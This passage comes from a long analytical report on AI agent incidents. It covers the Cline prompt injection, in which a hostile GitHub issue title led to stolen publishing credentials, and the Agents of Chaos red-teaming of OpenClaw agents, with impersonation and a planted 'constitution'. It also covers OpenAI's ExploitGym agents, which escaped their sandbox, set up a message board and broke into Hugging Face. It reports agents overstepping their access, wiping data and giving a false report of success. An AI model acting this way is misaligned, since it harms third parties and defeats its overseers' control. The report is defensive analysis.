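These methods work on data that a company or its suppliers hold, but they cannot recall a message someone has read or a payment that has reached another bank. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newer customers disappeared from its database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. Railway's later recovery probably shortened that work, but it came too late to prevent the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday.

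Restoring a database can cause new mistakes. Suppose a database records which invoices a company has sent, and an operator returns it to its state of two hours ago. Customers have already received the invoices from those two hours, but the database now lists them as unsent, so the billing program may send them again. The operator has to compare the restored data with the records of every outside service the company used during that time.

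Companies can also delay some outside actions. For example, an agent could place payments in a queue, and a separate program could send them an hour later unless somebody objects. This slows payments but gives people an hour to catch a mistake before the money is sent, after which the company can only ask for it back.

### The objection that this is bad permission management

Many engineers would say both incidents show ordinary carelessness with permissions. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway forum thread sungkhum started after the PocketOS deletion, one reply said customers should be fine if they don't leave the key to their live system in a random file. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that software developers should never rely on AI guardrails alone and should enforce the controls professionals already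 know.

They are largely right about prevention. A separate test database would have protected Lemkin's data, and a token that could only manage web addresses would have protected PocketOS's, whatever either agent did. A careless employee with the same access could have caused the same damage.

But the objection does not explain why these permissions caused harm when they did. PocketOS's token was safe enough while only ordinary scripts used it. Excessive permissions used to cause damage only when an attacker or a careless person used them, but an agent can do damage with them when it meets an obstacle in routine work. Companies have been accumulating such permissions for years, and PocketOS did not know what its token could do.

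Standing permissions also cannot express everything a user wants. Lemkin wanted the agent to keep helping him but to ask before each change. Most employees would follow that instruction after hearing it once, and companies rely on this when they give staff more access than a task requires. An operator who gives an agent the same access and instructions has less protection, unless software blocks each change until the user approves it.

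## Cline, 2026: a stranger's text leads to an unauthorised software release

On 17 February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding tool that developers install on their own computers. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also received a second AI agent they had not asked for. The intruder used a publishing credential that had probably leaked through a third agent, which Cline's developers had set up to sort incoming problem reports. A stranger could get this sorting agent to follow their instructions, which is a different failure from that of Lemkin's and Crane's agents, which had not followed instructions from their own users.

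### An agent that anyone could write to

Cline's developers publish its source code on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 they added an agent to respond to new issues. In *Clinejection* (2026), Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, describes how the agent worked. Each new issue started a job on a temporary computer, where software inserted the issue's title into a prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The agent could edit files, search the web and run any command on that computer.

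*Post-mortem*, the company's own account (Rizwan, 2026), reports that the developers had let the agent read Cline's code but not change it, and that it could write only to the issues. But the agent's job shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up repeated work, with the program that published a test version of Cline every night. That program had access to the publishing credentials.

Khan worked out how an outsider could get from an issue to those credentials.

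1. The outsider opens an issue with a title that the agent is likely to treat as a request to install some software.
2. The agent runs the installation command, which starts the outsider's program on the temporary computer.
3. The program replaces files in the shared cache with altered ones.
4. That night the publishing program loads the altered files, which send its credentials to the outsider.
5. The outsider uses a credential to publish a version of Cline.

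The model chose only the second step. Ordinary programs and the outsider carried out the others, so unlike the PocketOS agent, this agent did not work past a series of obstacles. It also had no chance to inspect the outsider's program, because the installation command fetched the program and immediately ran it. When Khan tried the first two steps on a copy of the project, the agent ran the command every time.

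### From the warning to the release

Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026. He tried to reach Cline three more times, got no useful answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

By then somebody else had probably exploited it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports, from public archives of GitHub activity, that an unknown account opened an issue with a hostile title on 28 January. Khan had run his tests on a public copy of the project, and Bargury thinks the account's owner found the method there. Khan noticed signs of tampering in the nightly publishing job between 31 January and 3 February. Bargury could not recover the program that the hostile issue was meant to install, so the link between this issue and the stolen credential is a strong inference but is not confirmed.

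When Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February, somebody deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which developers install the command-line version of Cline. The exposed token stayed active. The company checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked everything.

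On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0. The only change besides the version number was an added command that installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine. Cline published a corrected version almost eight hours later, at 11:23 a.m., and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, according to the security advisory reproduced in GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026).

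*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) put the number of downloads at about 4,000. The number of installations is less certain, since not every download is necessarily installed and one machine may download a package several times. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

People disagree about how dangerous the extra agent was. Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, sells protection against such releases, and he warned that OpenClaw could give an attacker a lasting foothold because it keeps a background service running. Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, said in The Hacker News that the installation did not start that service and that he considered the overall impact low. If Plate is right, most of the machines that received OpenClaw probably had an unwanted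 program sitting idle. Users could remove it with one command, but updating Cline left it in place.

The exposed credentials could also be used to publish Cline's extension for code editors, which can update itself and which the company says had been installed 5 million times. Cline replaced the credentials on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised release of the extension. If the intruder already had the credentials in early February, as the signs of tampering suggest, a malicious update to the extension could have reached far more machines than the npm release did.

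### Why the agent followed the title

A language model reads its prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. In Cline's set-up, the developers' instruction to respond to issues came first, followed by the stranger's title under the label "Title". The label was just more text in that sequence. The title sounded like a technical requirement, so the model was likely to continue with a command that met it.

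An unprotected input changed what the agent decided to do, and the computer ran the command because the agent had permission to run it.

Older software has a related weakness called SQL injection, named after the language that most databases use. For example, a shop's website might look up orders by pasting whatever name a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of database language instead of a name can turn the lookup into a deletion. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the meaning of the command before filling in the blank, so the visitor's text cannot change it.

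The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that prompt injection has no fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of its technical directors, explains that a model has no separate place for data and only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train it to favour their own instructions, mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can reword the same request indefinitely.

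David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection, though he does not claim to have proved it. He advises against using a language model where a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also worries that prompt injection could follow the pattern of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on unprotected databases. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications.

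According to Bargury's research, shortly before the same account reached Cline, it tried an older kind of injection on a test project belonging to the software company New Relic. An ordinary script there pasted a name chosen by an outside contributor into a command. A programmer can fix that flaw completely by making the script handle the name as plain text. Cline's developers could not do the same for the title, because the agent had to read it to do its job.

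### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long called a program that misuses its own permissions on someone else's behalf a "confused deputy". In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

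Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permissions for the user's output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which to use for each file. He proposed giving the compiler capabilities instead of file names. A capability identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it, so a user without the right to change the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

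Cline's agent was a deputy of this kind. It worked for the developers and used their permissions, but strangers supplied part of its instructions, so they could use those permissions without stealing them. The compiler in Hardy's case could only write to the wrong file, while the agent could run any command, so it could be misused in many more ways.

Capabilities alone would not prevent this, because an agent that holds several can still use the wrong one after reading a persuasive text. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Strangers had no permission to run commands on Cline's build system, so under this rule the sorting agent could not have run them either. Rizwan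 later took a similar view, writing that the set-up amounted to "giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

The rule also restricts useful actions. A personal assistant that reads a stranger's email may need to add a meeting to its owner's calendar, which the stranger cannot do. The owner then has to approve the entry or accept the small risk of a false meeting, which is much less serious than the risk of letting a stranger's text run commands on a computer.

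Cline's case was mainly a security failure. The agent's decision to install the software also fits the definition of a loss of control over decisions, because the developers had not authorised it and had nothing in place to stop it. However, they lost control of only that one step. The definition of a control incident that US agencies published in October 2026 leaves out prompt injection.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

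Many of the published success rates come from tests by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, describes contest scenarios in which agents write code, operate a computer or use other tools, and attackers try to make them do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

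*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, participants had to make an agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final message to the user. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the results. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was rare.

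Cline's sorting agent ran on the model with the lowest rate. Its 0.5% is an average over every attempt in the contest, including clumsy ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, the same model failed 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured figure of 63% suggests that attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed easily in others. Khan's tests, in which the agent complied every time, suggest that Cline's set-up was one of the easy ones. A benchmark's average rate is a poor guide to how any particular agent will behave, and an attacker could keep opening issues on GitHub for free.

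Newer models do better on Gray Swan's tests. The July 2026 figures below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's safety report on the model), as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The December figures come from a tracker that Gray Swan launched that month, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

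| Model | Published | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | – | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | – | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | – | 2.3% | iAfrica |
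| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | – | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | – | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The attacks may have changed between July and December, so small differences between the two sets mean little, but the gap between 2% and 94% is too large to explain that way. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, open models, which anyone can download and run, generally proved more vulnerable than closed ones. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, which makes the December figures more independent than a developer's own report. However, it also develops safety tests with Nvidia, which makes Nemotron.

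How often attacks succeed depends on where the agent works as well as on the model. In a coding environment, attacks that a tool adapted to Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, and extra safeguards cut this to 2.09%, VentureBeat reported. In a browser, attackers hijacked the model about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. Tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when the attack came directly through chat and more when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI calls the later GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

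The best result so far is evidence against the NCSC's pessimism. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. This is real progress that customers choosing a browser agent should take seriously. But even if future attacks resemble those in the test, zero successes in 129 trials is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%.

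Attackers also adapt. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described a test of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, which the testers developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. Those rates are out of date, but the gap between them is why Gray Swan keeps collecting new attacks. Even at Opus 5's attack success rate of 0.2%, an agent that met 1,000 hostile texts would act on about two of them.

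### Where an ordinary control would have stopped it

One issue title probably led to about 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised release. The effects spread through the ordinary systems that developers use to deliver updates quickly. Agents that exchange messages can also mislead one another, but in this case no second agent had to be fooled.

Limiting the agent's access to the command line could have stopped the attack at the earliest point. Khan recommended letting the agent read files and use only the GitHub functions it needed for sorting. A hostile title might then have produced a foolish reply or a wrong label, but it could not have started a program on the build system, whatever the model decided.

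Cline could also have kept the shared cache out of its publishing jobs, which would have added a few minutes to each build. Separate credentials for the nightly versions would have limited the damage from a theft, provided they could not also publish the version that ordinary users install.

The developers also had time to act. By Bargury's dates, the hostile issue appeared 27 days after Khan's first report, so a response within three weeks would have closed the route before anyone used it. After the theft, testing the old token would have shown that it still worked. This test is more reliable than checking a management page, and Cline now requires it.

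Cline's genuine npm releases already came with cryptographic proof of the automated build that produced them, but npm still accepted a release from anyone with a valid token. Plate points out that projects need to switch off the older, token-based route when they adopt the new one. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the missing proof 14 minutes after the release, but the package remained available for nearly eight hours. Users would have avoided this release if they had waited two days before installing any new version, a delay that StepSecurity's software can enforce.

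Khan argues that the agent made the first step of the attack much easier, though he agrees that each technique was already well known. Outsiders previously had to contribute code or take over a developer's account to reach a build system like Cline's, but the agent let them start by writing a sentence. Cline has since removed the sorting agent, and Rizwan says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

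## Agents of Chaos, 2026: two weeks of testing agents with email and chat

In February 2026 a group led from Northeastern University gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts and access to group chats, then invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. OpenClaw is the same agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as a series of cases.

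The software is widely used. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that by May OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, making it the sixth most-starred project on the site.

### Six agents and twenty testers

OpenClaw connects a language model to chat channels, tools, a memory and a scheduler. Four of the agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS's agent also used. Shapira and colleagues call an agent's operator its "owner".

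Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre), an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. It could install software and run any command, in some cases with administrator rights. Its memory and operating instructions were text files that OpenClaw added to the model's input at every turn. The agent could rewrite these files, so anyone who persuaded it to edit them could change its later behaviour.

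OpenClaw's developers advise against this kind of setup. In a revised version of their paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. They also gave the agents more command-line access than the default settings allow.

The agents did little on their own initiative, and most of their actions began with a message from a person. By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, and an agent can schedule its own tasks, but these agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions instead.

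The testing lasted two weeks and had no fixed script. The organisers encouraged volunteers from the lab and its collaborators to look for weaknesses creatively. The testers impersonated owners, applied emotional pressure, tried to waste the agents' resources and planted instructions in documents.

Shapira and colleagues say they found "at least ten significant security breaches", but they give no rule for what counts as significant when describing their method, so the number is best read as their own tally. The paper describes eleven main cases and five failed attempts. The project's online summary (Shapira, 2026) lists ten vulnerabilities and six safe behaviours, probably because one of the eleven cases is about two agents helping each other. Another case is about Moonshot's service cutting off answers on Hong Kong politics, which is a real problem for users but hardly a security breach.

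### Orders from people who were not the owner

One tester got Ash to hand over other people's emails. He complained on Discord that an email he had sent to Ash had gone missing, which was due to a technical error. He rejected each solution Ash offered, accused it of violating privacy and said time was running out. Then he asked for a table of all emails since the day before. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, with senders and subjects. It later gave him the full text of nine unrelated emails.

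The security weakness was that anyone in the chat could address an agent with full access to the mailbox. The agent, Ash, then decided that a stranger's urgency was a good enough reason to use that access. Software that released emails only at the owner's request would have blocked the transfer, however persuasive the tester was.

In a similar test, what Jarvis disclosed depended on how the request was worded. The researchers had planted invented personal details in the mailbox it managed. Jarvis refused to give a tester the social security number in one email, but when he asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number included. Infobae's *Agentes de caos* (2026) merges the two tests and describes the 124 records as complete emails containing bank details, which overstates what Ash disclosed.

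Some of the other examples of agents obeying strangers are weaker evidence. Doug and Mira listed folders and created files for people other than their owner, but according to Shapira's summary, the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked". An employee with that mandate might well list a folder for a colleague, though probably would not hand over a third person's mail.

Another tester changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and repeated requests that Ash had already refused. Ash noticed that his user ID, which Discord keeps constant, did not match Chris's, and refused again. The tester then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the name without checking the ID. It followed his instructions to delete the contents of its memory and configuration files, change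 its own name and give him administrative control.

This was almost entirely a security failure. The same changes would have been authorised if the real Chris had asked for them, so the fault lay in how Ash identified the person asking. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but a program that checked the ID would be more reliable, because the written rule, like Lemkin's code freeze, would only be text in the model's input.

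Email and other channels make the problem harder because they have no shared, dependable ID. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, warns that agents may also base trust on old approvals or on labels attached to a message, which an attacker can manipulate.

### A wiped mailbox and a false report

Natalie Shapira, the study's first author, asked Ash to keep a secret, an invented password that she sent by email. Ash agreed, but then revealed on a public Discord channel that the secret existed. She asked it to delete the email.

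Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. When she kept pressing, it looked for other methods and proposed resetting its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped the email software and settings from its machine and reported that the secret was gone.

Ash had removed its own means of reading the mailbox, but the email with the password was still on the servers of Proton, the email provider, where Chris could see it. Chris had to reinstall the email software by hand, which had taken a good deal of work the first time.

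The setup lacked a delete tool, and the unrestricted command line let Ash work around that gap, but neither required Ash to wipe anything. It could have asked Chris, or suggested that Shapira change the password, which would have made the email harmless. An approval step offers little protection if the agent chooses who gives the approval. Ash asked for confirmation twice, but it asked Shapira, who wanted the deletion, when only Chris, as the owner, could authorise the loss of his agent's email.

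Chris could rebuild the wiped setup. The false report could have done more harm if the password had been real, because its owner would have had no reason to change it. Like the Replit agent's wrong statement about the rollback, the report is not evidence that the agent intended to deceive. The reset command had worked, but Ash had not checked whether it achieved its purpose. The next day Ash wrote "Nuclear options work" on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where other agents could take the error as fact.

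Ash made a similar mistake after it published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected every remedy Ash offered. Ash deleted the names from its memory files and told him the record was gone, but they were still in the current conversation, which was part of the model's input. It then agreed to leave the server and announced more than a dozen times that it had stopped responding, but replied whenever somebody new addressed it. The episode ended when Chris, its owner, told Ash that the server belonged to it and that it could remove anyone who wanted it out. Ash immediately agreed to stay, so in this case Chris could still direct his agent.

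### What passed from one agent to another

The clearest case of spread began with a tester who proposed that he and Ash write a "constitution" for the Discord server.

1. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The tester could still edit the document.
2. He added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, a "security test day", Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down.
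3. He reminded Ash to read the constitution and act accordingly.
4. Ash sent Flux emails intended to make it shut down.
5. Ash also gave Jarvis the link and explained the document, although neither the tester nor the constitution had told it to.

The tester later added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server, including Shapira.

The security weakness was a memory file that pointed to a document under an outsider's control. This is a persistent form of prompt injection, because the tester could change Ash's instructions later without persuading it to save anything new. Ash decided to follow the rules and recommend them to Jarvis. Removing the link from Ash's memory would not have removed it from the messages Jarvis had received.

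The spread was more limited than the paper's phrase "cross-agent propagation of unsafe practices" might suggest. Jarvis received the link, but Shapira and colleagues do not report that it followed the rules, or that any agent shut down because of Ash's emails. They first wrote that Ash "readily complied" with the holidays, but in the revised text they report that Ash refused about half the time, and that the tester reworded the rules after each refusal until Ash complied.

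The revision also changes the reported length of a widely covered conversation between two agents, Ash and Flux, from nine days or more in the February paper to about an hour. A tester had told the agents to answer each other's messages. According to the revised text, they then ended the scheduled tasks that kept the exchange going. Infobae repeats the nine-day figure but corrects a viral post claiming the study had shown that agents spontaneously become Machiavellian when they compete. In the constitution case, for example, a person had written the harmful instructions.

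Flux once mistook its own Discord messages, which came back to it labelled with its user ID, for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public so that the two could compare. Ash correctly identified the mistake in messages of its own but did not tell Flux. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

Agents passed on useful knowledge in the same way. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and when Doug's first instructions failed on Mira's machine, the two found an alternative that worked. In another case, Shapira asked both agents to move a file. Mira complied, but Doug refused. After the agents posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to explore their files. Mira announced that it would refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no such rule in its memory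 files, so it may not have followed it in later conversations.

### The attacks that failed

The agents also resisted several attacks. A tester tried to make one of them broadcast a message that would spread malicious instructions to other agents, but the agent decoded the hidden text and refused. The tester put instructions in an image, typed fake system settings and used invented administrator tags in more than 14 variations, without success. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email even when Shapira described the task as a harmless technical challenge.

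Jarvis had already disclosed private emails when a tester asked it to change a bank account number in one of them. The emails were on storage that Jarvis could reach, and the tester argued that the designers must have intended it to use that access. Jarvis refused to bypass the normal email interface. Unlike PocketOS's agent, which had used a token it happened to find, Jarvis stayed within its authorisation even though it had wider access.

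A tester emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. The agents correctly rejected the claim, but only after asking Andy's Discord account whether it was genuine. An impostor in control of the account would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as confirmation, though both had relied on the same check.

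In these cases the agents tended to refuse requests that looked like known attacks, such as forgery or hidden code, and to accept requests that looked like office work. This matters for security because a thief can steal information by asking for a mailbox summary in ordinary language.

### How far the results reach

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures could happen, which takes only one good example. Their study can't show how often the failures happen. Several testers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The testers were also looking for failures, and as AI researchers they were better at finding them than most people who might write to an agent.

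Agents of Chaos had no control group, such as agents with OpenClaw's recommended settings or human assistants with the same mandate, so nobody can tell how much of the trouble came from the models and how much from the unusually open setup. The cases also don't support a ranking of Kimi against Claude, since different agents faced different testers and requests. Ash took part in seven of the eleven main cases.

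These limits weaken broad claims about "AI agents" more than they weaken the individual findings. The researchers kept logs and inspected the machines, so they had much better evidence that Ash's report was false than an agent's own account. They attribute many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a dependable representation of whom the agent serves and whom its actions affect. This is a plausible explanation for why the agents obeyed strangers, but the study did not test it against the simpler explanation that the owners had given everyone in the chat too much access.

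### Later tests

Nobody appears to have independently repeated the experiment with newer models. In April, AEGIS Labs (2026) set out to reproduce it with OpenClaw and the same two models, first without and then with a system that checks actions before they take effect. The company makes that system and designed the test to demonstrate it, so the attempt was not independent.

Other researchers have tested agents more systematically. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tests six agents of this type with 205 cases in 13 categories of attack. *ClawSafety* (2026) tests five models as personal agents and compares their safety in that role with their safety in chat. The five include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 and the two models from the original study. Fixed tests let researchers compare models, which two weeks of improvisation could not do. They are less suited to discovering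 something like the constitution trick, which a tester developed by talking to Ash and adapting to its refusals.

Newer models seem to work together better. Anthropic ran 12-hour simulations in which 10 to 80 agents wrote software together. As the groups grew, the agents merged a smaller proportion of their proposed changes into the shared code, with the steepest drops for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The newer Sonnet 5 was the only model that both kept this proportion high and shared code directly with other agents. But this proportion measures productivity, and an agent that cooperates well might also pass on a bad instruction more efficiently.

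A November 2026 item on Newsroom America points to that possibility. It reports a Harvard-affiliated preprint in which 94% of coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. The evidence on Ash and Jarvis has no such comparison group. But the item comes from an automated newsroom, so the figures need checking before they can be relied on.

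## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: test agents break into another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it ended. About 1,200 agents took part, and they wrote their own messages, whereas in *Agents of Chaos* a tester wrote the harmful rules that Ash passed on to Jarvis.

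The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of how well a model can hack. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, in sandboxes without internet access. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with hacking, to measure the models' full hacking ability.

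### From a missing file to a break-in

The agents left their first messages during training, two months before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that needed a protein database file on 12 May but couldn't reach it. OpenAI hadn't meant to set impossible tasks, but some were broken in training on this scale. The agent left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let its agents use: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. They didn't need to exploit a security flaw, because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the store.

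By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and visiting sites it was not allowed to access. The leaders who handled the incident in July did not know about the board or see why it mattered.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but ExploitGym is a hacking test, so signs of hacking may have looked normal.

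The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day responders found an administrator account that no employee had authorised and took the store offline. Over 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the route to administrator rights and rebuilt the store. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

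After OpenAI's repair closed their first route to the internet, agents reached it again just after midnight UTC on 8 July through another flaw in the store. By that afternoon they had a new message board. The CrowdStrike crashes, by contrast, could be ended by deleting one file. The model behind most of the agents had also gone through training while the first board and internet route existed, so rebuilding the store erased the messages but not anything the model had learned from using them.

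On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's internal systems early on 11 July and ran their own commands there that afternoon. Within 13 hours of those first commands they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. On 13 July they downloaded some of the company's source code.

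### How the attack ended

OpenAI's staff did not knowingly stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. They included the attack's most important coordinators, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to investigate after the incident. METR thinks an outside process probably killed these agents but doesn't know which one.

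Hugging Face's detection system, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. The last agent action it recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that an AI agent system had carried it out, but the public did not yet know whose system it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

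Two days later, OpenAI's staff traced an alert about unusual activity in the company's systems to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

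The table shows how long each event preceded the start of containment.

| Event | Date | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team sees the message board and internet access | about 26 May | 55 |
| Responders investigate an alert and let the run continue | 27 June | 23 |
| Responders find that agents control the package store | 5 July | 15 |
| Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's machines | 11 July | 9 |
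| Hugging Face announces the break-in | 16 July | 4 |

The 55 days are approximate because OpenAI does not give an exact date for its team's observation. OpenAI dates its first containment measures to 20 July, but its list of events has responders starting to stop the test runs on the evening of 19 July. Using the earlier date would shorten every interval by a day.

Containment was also slow to finish. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff had reported that all runs of the research model and closely related models were shut down, but OpenAI then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

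### The scale and the damage

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that are in place when OpenAI's customers use it.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Finding the board may have greatly changed what an agent did next, but the agents that found it were not a random sample, because they were often already looking for a way to cheat.

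At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 workers, the production systems that process datasets. They copied four private code repositories, parts of some private datasets, and credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging system. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Those actions began on 9 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion itself lasted about two and a half days, according to another extract from the timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

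OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. Agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached a released product. They also took over a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company, though Modal says its own platform remained secure.

Hugging Face could repair some of the damage by replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding machines, but it could not undo the copying of private data. Agents placed some of that data in public datasets, and even after its removal, nobody can rule out that a stranger has a copy.

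### How each weakness led to a choice

The weaknesses the agents used would be familiar to any security engineer. Each one gave the agents something new to act on.
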